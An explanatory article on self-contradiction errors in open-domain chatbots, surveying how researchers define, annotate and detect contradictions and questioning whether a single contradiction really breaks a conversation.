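# Contradiction errors in open-domain dialogue systems, and whether a single one can break a conversation

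## Open-domain dialogue and dialogue breakdown

An open-domain dialogue system is a chatbot that converses on any topic, without a fixed task. Its replies sometimes contradict one another. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) recorded an exchange in which a person asked a chatbot what it did for a living, and it replied, "I am a stay at home mom." When the person asked how many kids it had, it said that it had none yet but planned to get married soon.

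An utterance is everything one speaker says in one turn, and the context of a reply is the utterances that precede it. A contradiction error is a reply that cannot reasonably be true together with something already said or established in the conversation. A self-contradiction is a contradiction error in which both conflicting claims come from the same speaker, as with the childless mom. Researchers often say a self-contradiction can damage a conversation at once, but whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by damage.

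*Text Chat Dialogue Corpus Construction and Analysis of Dialogue Breakdown* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes chatbots from task-oriented systems, the other main type of dialogue system. A task-oriented system helps the user get something done, like booking a table, and usually keeps an explicit list of the facts it needs, such as the day, the hour and the number of guests. A chatbot has no such task and often keeps no such list. This makes harm to a conversation harder to measure. An observer can see when a booking fails, and *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) uses a collection of task-oriented dialogues in which a dialogue counts as a failure if, for instance, the user hangs up or asks for a human agent. Casual talk about movies has no equivalent sign of failure, so researchers have to ask people how well the conversation is going.

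### Three generations of chatbots

The oldest evidence comes from rule-based and retrieval systems. A rule-based system matches the user's words against hand-written patterns and fills in a prepared reply. A retrieval system picks its reply from a stored collection of sentences, and it can contradict itself because many different people, with different jobs and families, wrote those sentences. The first large studies of breakdown date from this era. In *Fatal or not?*, Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues (2015) had 116 users hold 1,146 text chats in Japanese with a system built on a commercial service from the telephone company NTT Docomo, which combined several language-processing techniques.

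Neural chatbots, which learn from large amounts of recorded conversation and compose new replies, followed between about 2015 and 2022. Facebook's BlenderBot appears most often in research on contradiction. The generations overlap, since Nie and colleagues tested neural retrieval models and hybrids alongside purely generative ones. They also observed that size alone had not solved the problem, as the largest BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), still contradicted itself.

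Today's chatbots are large language models, general-purpose systems that also write code and answer factual questions. ChatGPT made them widely popular from late 2022. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT alongside seven other systems, most of them from the BlenderBot and Plato families. They found that ChatGPT also produced contradictions, though the version they tested is now old.

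Error rates from the first two generations therefore can't be used as estimates for a current model. But the older studies are still somewhat useful for understanding how people react to a contradiction, since a reader who finds the childless mom baffling would presumably find her just as baffling if a newer model had written the line.

### How a neural system produces a reply

A neural chatbot takes the context as its input and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come first in the reply. It selects one, adds it to the input, and computes the probabilities again for the next word, until it selects a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

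P(reply | context) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | context, word 1) × …

Some systems draw at random from the most likely words at each step. Others use beam search, which extends several partial replies in parallel and ends with a short list of candidates. These systems then output the candidate with the highest likelihood, according to *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* (2022).

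By default, this procedure doesn't check the reply against a record of what either speaker has said. The earlier statement is normally in the input, and it affects the probabilities because people in the training conversations mostly stay consistent, but it is one influence among many. "I don't have any kids yet" is an ordinary answer to a question about kids, and the system gives that answer if the latest question weighs more heavily than a remark two turns back. To add such a check, Nie and colleagues trained a separate program to spot contradictions and used it to reorder BlenderBot's candidates.

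Large language models still generate text word by word. Developers now also train them on human feedback, and Ghassel and colleagues note that this training aims to reduce incoherent output. Many models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which may expose a contradiction. Neither the training nor the reasoning guarantees that a model checks its answer against earlier turns.

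### What people expect of a reply

The usual explanation of why a contradiction should hurt goes back to the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that talk is normally a cooperative effort, in which each speaker expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. This is his cooperative principle. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

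- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice considered some of his conversational maxims more important than others. He remarked that someone who talks at too great length is criticised less harshly than someone who says something he believes to be false, which violates the maxim of Quality. The other maxims arguably apply only once the hearer can assume that the speaker is respecting Quality. Nie and colleagues classify self-contradiction as a violation of this maxim, which would make it a serious error.

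Speakers can contradict themselves without breaking Grice's maxim against saying what they believe to be false. Two incompatible statements show that at least one is false, but the speaker may have misremembered or changed their mind. Maxims also often conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, and a speaker may have to choose between saying too little and saying something without evidence. A chatbot faces a similar choice when a user asks about its job. If it truthfully says it has none, it gives the user little to talk about. An invented job is more interesting, but the bot can easily contradict it when answering the next question.

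Grice also allowed that the purpose of a casual conversation may be indefinite enough to leave the speakers "very considerable latitude". In his theory, when someone blatantly breaks a maxim, the hearer looks for an interpretation in which the speaker is still cooperating. A user might take the childless mom as a joke, for example. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that people will mind a contradiction, but that they will first try to make sense of it.

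Conversation also has a more local order. Schegloff and Sacks's *Opening up Closings*, an early work in the sociological study of recorded talk, describes adjacency pairs, which are two consecutive utterances by different speakers in which the first calls for a second of a matching type. A greeting calls for a greeting, an offer for an acceptance or refusal, and a question for an answer. Once a speaker has recognizably produced the first part, they should stop and the other speaker should supply the second.

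The bot's reply about having no kids satisfies this rule because it answers the person's question. The reply contradicts an earlier utterance outside the pair, but a user who has forgotten that utterance would notice nothing wrong. If the bot had ignored the question, the user would have noticed immediately.

Computational linguists study contradictions between sentences as part of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "I am a stay at home mom" entails "I am a parent", contradicts "I have never had children", and is neutral towards "I live in Ohio". In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released 570,000 labelled sentence pairs for training programs on this task. The people who wrote the sentences worked from image captions, which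 differ from chat. Nie and colleagues adapted the method to dialogue and merged entailment and neutrality into a single label because they only needed to identify contradictions.

### Dialogue breakdown and its three labels

Dialogue breakdown is a point at which the user finds it difficult or impossible to continue the conversation. To locate such points, Higashinaka and colleagues asked 24 annotators to read 100 of the Japanese chats from *Fatal or not?* and give every system utterance one of three labels:

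- Not a breakdown: the conversation is easy to continue.
- Possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
- Breakdown: it is difficult to continue at all.

The labels have lasted. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems with the help of language models, still uses them.

In one of the chats, a user asked whether the system knew what movie would be on that Friday night, and it replied "Yes, yes." Four annotators saw no breakdown, eleven a possible one and nine a full one. Whether the reply counts as a breakdown depends on how the votes are combined. In *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues report on a 2015 competition for programs that predict these labels. They used the most frequent label if its share exceeded a threshold, and "not a breakdown" otherwise. With the threshold at one half, "Yes, yes." is not a breakdown,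 because no label reaches twelve votes. Ghassel and colleagues merge the two breakdown labels and count a reply as a breakdown if together they make up at least half of the votes. By that rule the same reply is a breakdown, because the two labels have twenty of the 24 votes.

Disagreement of this kind is normal here, and researchers report it as Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the 100 chats, annotators used the three labels about 59, 22 and 19 percent of the time. Two labels drawn at random from that mix would match with a probability of 0.59² + 0.22² + 0.19², or about 0.43. The reported kappa was 0.28, which implies that pairs of annotators actually agreed about 59 percent of the time:

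(0.59 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.28

The annotators' agreement was a little over a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. On the competition's test chats, which members of the public labelled, kappa was lower, at 0.20.

When Higashinaka and colleagues merged the two breakdown labels in the original chats, kappa rose to 0.40. Annotators agree moderately well that something has gone wrong, but less well on how badly. This is a problem for anyone claiming that an error breaks a conversation, because the claim depends on distinguishing a minor disruption from one that ends the conversation.

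The labels are also limited because annotators judged how hard it would be to continue if they were the user, not whether the user would actually give up. The organizers thought predicting that would be guesswork. The chats don't show whether users would have given up either, because the researchers fixed each one at 21 utterances. After "Yes, yes." the user carried on and said the movie was unfamiliar.

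Some later definitions of breakdown don't depend on whether the user has difficulty. Ghassel and colleagues set out to detect a breakdown "in coherence, relevance, or consistency". Under that wording, a contradictory reply is a breakdown whatever the user does next, so the claim that contradictions cause breakdowns is true by definition. The claim can be tested only if breakdown means trouble for the user.

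### The claim that contradictions disrupt and cost trust

Nie and colleagues write that self-contradictions by chatbots are "often jarring" and "immediately disrupt the conversational flow", and that inconsistent bots fail to win the user's trust. They reason that people bring to chatbots many of the expectations they have of other people, and that a contradiction violates Grice's maxim of Quality. Their experiments measure how well programs detect contradictions and how much such a detector can reduce them, but not what users do after reading one.

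Later work mostly repeats the claim rather than examining it. Sato and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues for the claim that contradictions disrupt conversation, and add that they need attention "even if they are relatively infrequent". Sato (2024), in *Automatic Evaluation of Consistency in Dialogue System Responses*, counts contradictions among the errors that make users less willing to talk and lead to breakdown. Sato supports this with a 2003 study, which long predates neural chatbots.

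The claim could still be true, but it needs testing, and its two parts, immediate disruption and loss of trust, require different evidence. Breakdown labels are useful for studying the disruption but much less so for studying trust, which a user might lose gradually or while continuing to chat comfortably.

The standard example of a contradiction causing a breakdown comes from the report on the 2015 competition, in which a system says that it is nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it is fun to go shopping with somebody. Higashinaka and colleagues wrote that the second remark was "likely" to cause a breakdown, choosing that word because such judgments are highly subjective. A decade later, Ghassel and colleagues reprinted the example as a common breakdown scenario, without the hedge. It is also not obvious that the two remarks contradict each other, since plenty of people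 enjoy shopping both alone and with others.

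## What counts as a contradiction in a conversation

Whether the two remarks about shopping contradict each other depends on the standard. The strictest standard comes from logic, where a contradiction is a statement together with its own denial, P and not-P. The law of non-contradiction rules out every such pair:

¬(P ∧ ¬P)

Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) presents it, is that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of a subject at the same time and in the same respect. The time condition matters in conversation. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) collected nearly 12,000 short Chinese conversations with chatbots. In one of them, a user asks whether the bot has had breakfast, and it says that it has and is about to arrive at work. When the user asks again, it says "Not yet." If the two answers had come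 in the opposite order, the bot could have eaten in between, and there would be no contradiction.

Logicians also distinguish contradictories from contraries. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. "I am a stay at home mom" and "I don't have any kids yet" are contraries, because both would be false if the speaker were a mother with an office job. A user who notices the clash therefore cannot tell which statement is false, or whether both are.

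Other pairs only seem contradictory. Aristotle described statements like "Some Greeks are bald" and "Some Greeks aren't bald" as "only verbally opposed", since both can be true. The shopping remarks are probably similar.

### The standard of an ordinary reader

Under a strict logical test, two sentences contradict each other only if no possible situation would make both true. This test is too narrow for most practical purposes. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) counted two texts as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. De Marneffe's single-author paper with the same title illustrates the difference with "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Both could be true if each sold the other a boat, but most readers would take them as conflicting accounts of one sale. Feinmann, a researcher at the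 Polish Academy of Sciences, also argues that the standard logical definitions do little to explain why some sentences feel contradictory.

De Marneffe's instructions asked annotators to imagine two documents from about the same time, one containing each passage, and judge whether it was very unlikely that both passages could be true. Annotators also had to be able to state a clear basis for the conflict. In one pair, the first text reported that the Iranian politician Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary were found murdered in August 1991, and the second that Bakhtiar died in 1989. This pair counts as a contradiction because it is very implausible that the bodies lay undiscovered for more than 18 months. Two reports of bombings that each killed five people, one in Mosul and the other south of Baghdad, do not count because they probably describe different attacks.

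Some contradictions are obvious from wording such as a negation, a pair of opposites or two different numbers. Others depend on what the reader knows. De Marneffe gives the example of a report that police defused rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, followed by a report that 100 people were injured. To see the conflict, the reader has to work out that defused rockets cannot go off. Contradictions in chat can require the same kind of reasoning. One bot in CDCONV says that it works two or three hours a day, then gives its working hours as 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m.

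The word "reasonably" in the definition of a contradiction error refers to this looser standard, which makes the definition more useful but less exact. The shopping remarks would probably still count as consistent, but an annotator who took the first as a general preference for shopping alone could argue that they contradict each other.

### The task in formal terms

Nie and colleagues defined contradiction detection for dialogue as a formal task. The input is a list of utterances in order:

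x = {u₀, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ}

The last utterance, uₙ, is the reply being judged. The output is a label y, which is 1 if uₙ contradicts anything earlier in the conversation and 0 otherwise. Preferably, the output also includes a set I ⊆ {0, 1, …, n−1} of the indices of the earlier utterances that uₙ contradicts.

In the exchange with the stay-at-home mom, the bot asks what the person does for a living (u₀), and the person answers (u₁). The bot then says it is a stay-at-home mom (u₂), the person asks about kids (u₃), and the bot says it has none (u₄). The correct output is y = 1 and I = {2}.

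A statement can contradict more than one earlier remark. In another dialogue from the same collection, one speaker tells another who got cigarette ash on their work pants that it "sucks really bad" and agrees that it must be embarrassing. The same speaker later says that ash stains are not a big deal, which conflicts with both earlier remarks. Zheng and colleagues observed that chatbots rarely contradict several turns at once.

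Under this definition, the same utterance can be a contradiction in one conversation but not in another. Nie and colleagues used this to build a test for their detectors. In one dialogue, a speaker reacts to a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver with "Oh, disgusting" and later says that it sounds delicious. When the researchers deleted the earlier reaction, the later remark no longer contradicted anything, so the correct label changed from 1 (contradiction) to 0 (no contradiction).

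Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, instead ask whether a dialogue contains a self-contradiction anywhere. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that it cannot eat spicy food and later claims to eat it every day. Their version suits checking a finished transcript, whereas a developer can use Nie and colleagues' version to check a reply before the user sees it. Sato and colleagues' annotators compared each reply only with the earlier utterance that the latest question followed up, so a reply could pass this test and still contradict something else in the conversation.

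The researchers also required different amounts of agreement between annotators. For their test data, Nie and colleagues kept only contradictions that three additional annotators all confirmed. Sato and colleagues labeled a reply contradictory if at least two of three annotators judged it so, and consistent only if all three judged it consistent. A reply that only one annotator found contradictory received neither label.

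### Why two sentences are not enough

De Marneffe's annotators compared two isolated passages. Unless there was clear evidence otherwise, they had to assume that matching descriptions, such as "a woman" in both texts, referred to the same person. In a chat, this assumption can make compatible statements look contradictory. The person says, "I work in a doctor's office," and the bot then says that it is a stay-at-home mom. A reader who saw only these two sentences and assumed that "I" was the same person in both would think they conflict, but each speaker is describing their own life.

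One solution is to compare each reply only with what the same speaker said before, as Nie and colleagues' best detector does. But the meaning of a speaker's words often depends partly on what the other speaker said. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a pronoun may refer to something the other person brought up. Short answers are an even clearer case, because the meaning of "yes" depends on the question.

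Two conversations from Zheng and colleagues show how looking only at the bot's side can produce the wrong verdict in either direction:

| Conversation | User's question | Bot's reply | Meaning in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Do you like noodles? | I love to eat rice! | I love rice |
| Food | Don't you like noodles? | I dislike! | I dislike noodles |
| Animals | What animals do you like? | Dogs, cats | I like dogs and cats |
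| Animals | What animals do you dislike? | I dislike cats. I like all the other animals | I dislike cats |

In the conversation about food, the bot first says it loves rice, then expresses dislike without naming a food. A reader who sees only the bot's replies may assume the second is also about rice, so the two seem to conflict. But the user's question shows that the second reply is about noodles, and someone can love rice and dislike noodles.

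In the conversation about animals, by contrast, the bot's replies contradict each other only when read with the question. "Dogs, cats" is just a list on its own, but as an answer it means that the bot likes both animals, which is incompatible with its later statement that it dislikes cats. A program that reads only the bot's sentences could therefore miss this contradiction and report one about food that does not exist.

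### Contradiction as a clash of commitments

Wen and colleagues also asked language models to remove contradictions from dialogues by rewriting the earlier utterance, the later one or both. Speakers in a live conversation cannot rewrite what they have said, but they can take it back. Philosophers who study argument describe this in terms of commitments, which are statements that others take a speaker to have accepted and may ask the speaker to stand by or withdraw.

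In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin developed formal models of dialogue in which each participant has a commitment store, a running record of their commitments. Rules determine which moves add a statement to the store and which remove one. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, argues that a commitment is something other people infer from what a speaker says and does, not a state of mind, and that the speaker may privately believe something else. The concept is convenient for chatbots because a reader can identify their commitments from the transcript. Grice's maxim of Quality is harder to apply because it concerns what a speaker believes, and it is unclear whether a chatbot believes anything.

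After the bot says that it is a stay-at-home mom, its store contains at least these statements:

{I am a stay at home mom; I have at least one child}

When it answers the question about kids, the store becomes:

{I am a stay at home mom; I have at least one child; I have no children}

The bot has added a new commitment without withdrawing the ones that conflict with it. If it had said that it was only joking about being a mom, that would have withdrawn the first two statements and left its commitments consistent. The same applies to a person who openly changes their mind, though people do not always say when they have.

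The bot never said that it had a child, but the statement is in the store because being a mom implies it, and implied commitments count. The withdrawal of commitments is a main theme of Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarizes and extends their account. In Krabbe's running example, someone argues that good skating weather will continue because the almanac predicts it. That person is also committed to the almanac being reliable, since the argument fails otherwise.

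Walton and Krabbe also recognize "dark-side commitments," which a speaker has not expressed in the dialogue and others can only infer from the speaker's background or behavior. In Walton's example, a man named Smith often tells his wife that family comes before work, but when their daughter falls ill at day care, he argues for staying at a business meeting. His wife can object that his conduct shows a stronger commitment to his job, although he never said so.

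A speaker can become committed to a statement just by going along with it. Krabbe distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. Every assertion is also a concession. A chatbot that accepts what a user says has conceded it, even without evidence of its own, and a later reply can conflict with that concession.

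The stores also record who made each claim. De Marneffe treats conflicting reports as a contradiction regardless of their source, which helps someone comparing news stories but would produce false alarms in a conversation. A bot can say that its brother loves cats and that it can't stand them without contradicting itself, because only the second statement commits it to a view about its own tastes.

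### When a speaker has to resolve the clash

Krabbe distinguishes withdrawing a statement from denying that one ever made it. A transcript would settle a dispute over whether someone said something, but withdrawal is a different problem because the other person was counting on the statement and may have built on it. Krabbe therefore thinks that a withdrawal should often have consequences. Someone who gives up one premise of an argument usually has to give up the other premises that worked together with it. Similarly, a bot that withdraws its claim to be a mom should not go on to describe its daughter's school.

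Speakers are sometimes required to withdraw a commitment. In one of Hamblin's systems, a participant can be committed to both S and not-S until the other participant makes a move called "Resolve S", which requires the first to give up one of the two. Krabbe illustrates the rule with a speaker who, when asked, says that he never answers a question. The questioner gets him to confirm that this was his answer, then points out that he has just answered a question. The speaker replies "Well, sometimes", which withdraws his claim that he never does.

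In such a system, an inconsistency can remain in a speaker's store without requiring a response unless someone challenges it. This is relevant to the claim that contradictions disrupt conversation immediately, since a user may not notice a contradiction or may ignore it.

Krabbe expects an occasional withdrawal to do little harm in real life, but writes that frequent withdrawals, or withdrawing a statement vital to the argument, can be "utterly disruptive". Walton similarly writes that being caught in an inconsistency is a major problem but not always a devastating one. Neither measured the effect, and both were mainly discussing arguments, in which one person tries to build a case from what the other has accepted. Small talk usually depends less on any one statement.

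### What a reply can conflict with

Contradictions differ in what the reply conflicts with. The table gives an example of each kind and shows where it falls in the scheme Zheng and colleagues used for CDCONV. The persona and iPhone examples are hypothetical, and the rest come from CDCONV.

| The reply conflicts with | Example | Category in CDCONV |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's earlier words | A bot says that it likes black, white and gray, then that it hates blue and gray | History contradiction |
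| The partner's words | A user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the bot later says it doesn't know when they bloom | History contradiction |
| Another part of the same reply | A user asks whether the bot has children, and it replies, "No, I only have a daughter" | Intra-sentence contradiction |
| An assigned persona | A developer's profile places the bot in Beijing, but it tells a user that it lives in Shanghai | None |
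| Facts about the world | A bot gives the wrong year for the release of the first iPhone | None |

The standard form of self-contradiction is a conflict with something the same speaker said earlier. A speaker here is one side of the conversation, even if more than one author writes that side. Sato and colleagues had chatbots continue one side of existing conversations. In one example, speaker A says that they hurt their toe doing ballet, and speaker B asks whether they practice often. A chatbot replying as speaker A said, "I have never done ballet". This counts as a self-contradiction because the chatbot was speaking as A, even though it had not written A's earlier statement.

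A speaker makes a partner contradiction when they wrongly deny or misremember what the other speaker said. Ordinary disagreement does not count. If a user says tennis is boring, the bot can say it loves tennis without error, because each speaker is committed only to their own opinion.

The chrysanthemum example is less straightforward. The user told the bot that the flowers bloom in autumn, and the bot went along with this, replying that autumn was its lucky season. It then claimed not to know when they bloom and asked the user to tell it. This claim is logically compatible with the flowers blooming in autumn, but it conflicts with what the bot had already accepted. That conflict is easier to explain in terms of commitments than by comparing the two sentences.

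Nie and colleagues' formal task includes partner contradictions, since a reply may contradict anything earlier in the conversation. Their data from chats between people and bots are narrower, because they asked workers to mark replies in which the bot contradicted itself. Those data therefore provide little evidence of how often bots contradict what users have told them.

A contradiction within one reply doesn't fit the formal task, because the set I contains only earlier utterances. A reply can also contradict both itself and an earlier utterance. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, a speaker has made plans to travel to a new place. The language model Opt-66B, answering for that speaker, says, "I've been to this place before", then adds that the place is in a country the speaker has never visited. The reply contradicts itself, and its first half also contradicts the earlier statement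 that the place was new.

### Role confusion

Zheng and colleagues arrived at their categories by reading 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. They write a conversation as u₁, b₁, …, uₙ, bₙ, where u is an utterance by the user and b one by the bot, and ask what the bot's latest reply, bₙ, contradicts:

- Intra-sentence contradiction: two separate parts of bₙ are incompatible with each other.
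- Role confusion: bₙ reads more like the user's answer to the bot's previous utterance, bₙ₋₁, than like the bot's answer to the user's latest one, uₙ.
- History contradiction: bₙ conflicts with the preceding dialogue.

In one example of role confusion, a user asks what grade the bot is in. The bot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks about the user. The user replies only with a hesitant "Emm". The bot then says it is older than the user and in the third year of senior high school. This would have been a sensible answer from the user, but the bot has answered its own question as if it were the user.

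Zheng and colleagues separate such cases from history contradictions because they think a history contradiction has to be a genuine reply to the user. The distinction may help developers investigate why a system loses track of who is speaking. It may matter less to the user, who sees the same bot claim to be in two different grades. A reply can be both a case of role confusion and a self-contradiction, because role confusion describes the apparent error in producing the reply, while the other two categories describe what the reply conflicts with.

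Some errors that resemble contradictions are hard to classify. In one of Sato and colleagues' conversations, a speaker describes photographing the snow over the weekend. The other speaker replies that they only had rain, and asks whether the first had a nice weekend. The chatbot Plato-2, replying for the first speaker, says that it enjoyed "the cold rain". It has confused its partner's weather with its own. But it does answer the question, so under Zheng and colleagues' definition the reply would probably be a history contradiction.

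Of the contradictions in the 200 conversations, 54 percent were history contradictions, 18 percent were role confusion and 16 percent were intra-sentence contradictions. Most of the rest conflicted with facts or with time-sensitive information, such as the time of the chat. These systems are old, so the shares help illustrate the categories but don't indicate how often current models make each kind of error.

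Annotators gave each reply in the full CDCONV collection only one label. They checked for an intra-sentence contradiction first, then for role confusion, then for a history contradiction, and stopped at the first that applied. A reply that contradicted both itself and an earlier turn counted only as an intra-sentence contradiction, so the collection may understate how many replies contradict the history.

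The annotators also recorded the subject of each history contradiction. About 98 percent concerned the speaker's attributes (such as job, home or family), opinions or experiences. This is partly because the researchers mostly began with questions about the bot itself, to draw out specific claims that it might later contradict.

### Conflicts with outside information

Zheng and colleagues call a contradiction intrinsic if both conflicting claims appear in the conversation. It is extrinsic if the conversation conflicts with outside information, such as a profile or a fact about the world. CDCONV covers only intrinsic contradictions. Sato and colleagues make a similar distinction and also leave out conflicts with personas and outside facts.

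A persona is a profile that a developer gives a chatbot in advance, often including a name, a home and some tastes. The user normally can't see it. If the profile lists the bot's home as Beijing but the bot says it lives in Shanghai, only the developer can see the error. If the bot has already told the user it lives in Beijing, the same reply is also a self-contradiction.

Some factual errors are easier for users to spot than others. The title of Nie and colleagues' paper, *I like fish, especially dolphins*, contains an error that they acknowledge in a footnote, since dolphins are mammals. Many readers would notice this, but fewer would notice a wrong release date for a phone.

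A contradiction can depend on outside knowledge and still be intrinsic. When a user asked one of the bots in CDCONV whether it disliked animals, it replied that it didn't like them but liked dogs. A reader has to know that dogs are animals to see the problem, but that fact only connects two claims that are both in the reply.

The claim that one contradiction can break a conversation is mainly about intrinsic contradictions, especially self-contradictions and partner contradictions. A user can in principle recognize these because both conflicting statements are in the chat. When a response contradicts a persona or an outside fact, the user may have no way to tell.

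## Borderline cases and similar errors

### Changes of mind and corrections

A speaker who says "I hate horror movies" and later "I love horror movies" has made a contradiction error. If the later remark is "I've come to love horror movies", there is no error, because the speaker has acknowledged the change and replaced the old commitment.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) builds this exception into a program that scores chatbots by recording the claims in a conversation. For example, a user launching a coffee brand gives its slogan as "Morning Spark: Fueling your day", then asks to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The program leaves the old slogan out of the comparison because it might otherwise report a conflict. The exception covers only changes that the user asks for, but a bot's change of mind deserves the same treatment if the bot announces it. Wen and colleagues use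 stricter wording, counting "changes in attitude" as self-contradictions without exempting announced ones, although their example, about spicy food, contains no announcement.

Some changes need no announcement because enough time has passed. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that remember facts about a user across many conversations, using simulated histories that ran from 2022 to 2025. A simulated user could move house or change jobs between conversations, but their birthplace could not change. "I live in Osaka" followed months later by "I live in Tokyo" is an ordinary update, whereas "I was born in Osaka" followed by "I was born in Tokyo" is a contradiction however long the gap.

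Researchers do not always distinguish updates from contradictions. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) gives the example of someone who has not yet had a Covid test and later reports a positive result. It calls the two sentences contradictory, although each was true when the speaker said it. The confusion is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, Aristotle thought that change had misled some earlier philosophers into accepting contradictions. They saw opposites arise from the same thing and inferred that it must have had both properties.

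Corrections are not contradiction errors either. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a language model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto. The user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and the model answers "Max Bruch." It doesn't say it was wrong, but the exchange makes clear that the new answer replaces the old one.

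Repeating "Tchaikovsky" would have been consistent but wrong. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) measured how often models make this kind of error by giving them clues about a video one at a time. When a new clue ruled out their previous answer, 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, repeated it in 29 to 65 percent of cases, and four frontier models did so in about 15 to 29 percent.

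Users can also change their minds, and a bot that keeps following the old request then conflicts with what the user now wants. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that models were on average 5.55 percentage points less accurate when a user revised a task partway through a conversation than when the task stayed the same.

### Jokes, hedges and preferences

A joke or a line of role-play does not commit the speaker to its literal content. Shil and Samui's program applies a similar idea to advice and hypothetical remarks. It labels each claim as a statement, advice or a hypothetical, and compares only claims with the same label.

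Role-play complicates this because the character's claims are separate from the bot's own. Suppose a bot playing a pirate says that it lost its left leg in a storm. If it then drops the role and says that it has no body, it has not contradicted itself. If the pirate later complains of a blister on his left foot, he has contradicted himself, and a user who cares about the story may well mind. A contradiction meant as a joke is excusable only if the user can tell that the bot is joking.

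A hedged statement commits a speaker to less than an unhedged one. "I had a steak last night" contradicts "I never eat meat" but not "I rarely eat meat". The line is harder to draw when only the emphasis shifts. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations with planted errors to test automatic judges, and one of its recipes for a subtle self-contradiction is to change "primary factor" to "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, since the primary factor may be one of several. The weaker wording suggests that the factor is not the main one, but that is not enough to establish a contradiction.

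Vague words leave even more room for apparent contradictions that aren't errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a person who, when asked whether they were pleased, replies, "Well, I was and I wasn't." Most listeners would take this to mean that the person was pleased in one way but not in another. Some people will accept that a person of borderline height is both tall and not tall. A chatbot that calls a movie long and later says it isn't really that long has probably not made an error.

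Preferences often depend on circumstances. Tao and colleagues describe a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, which is consistent. If a speaker leaves out the conditions, whether two statements conflict depends on the kind of claim. Shil and Samui distinguish properties that can have several values at once from those that allow only one. "I like coffee" and "I like milk" are compatible, but "My favorite drink is coffee" and "My favorite drink is milk" conflict unless the speaker supplies a condition.

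### The promising interview

A reader with enough imagination can reconcile almost any two statements by assuming extra facts. For example, a speaker who says she is a stay-at-home mom and that she has no children might be calling herself a mom to her dogs. A useful definition of contradiction therefore has to limit which extra facts a reader may assume, and the natural limit is what an ordinary reader would readily supply.

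Sato and colleagues give a borderline example. Speaker A says, "I had a promising interview today!" and speaker B asks how it went. The chatbot Plato-2, answering for A, says that it thinks it did well "because they called me back to set up an interview." If this means the interview A just had, the reply makes no sense, because that interview is already over. If it means a second interview, the reply is consistent. Second interviews are common, and "called me back" suggests one, so the reply is better described as unclear than as contradictory. It violates Grice's maxim of Manner, which requires clarity, but not necessarily his maxim of Quality.

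It can be hard to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two conflict only if they are about the same boat. If annotators never assumed a shared event, they would find contradictions only between sweeping claims, and if they always assumed one, they would make some odd judgements. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) extended this kind of labelling to more varied and abstract text. Annotators mostly agreed, which was a surprise because the problem had been expected to be serious.

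Annotators agreed much less about contradictions in chatbots' replies than in people's. Sato and colleagues looked at replies in which at least one of three workers saw a contradiction. The other two also saw it in 78.4 percent of cases when people had written the replies, but in only 30.4 percent when chatbots had generated them. Sato and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to produce ambiguous wording, citing the interview as an example. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) offers some support from isolated sentences, where ambiguity explained much of the variation in annotators' labels.

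The two sets of replies are not directly comparable, however. The human-written contradictions come from Nie and colleagues, who asked people to contradict the conversation on purpose, so most were probably clear. The chatbots had no such instruction. Sato and colleagues had each one produce 100 candidate replies and used a detection program to pick the one most likely to be contradictory. The program mistakenly picked many consistent replies too, and any of these could receive a stray vote.

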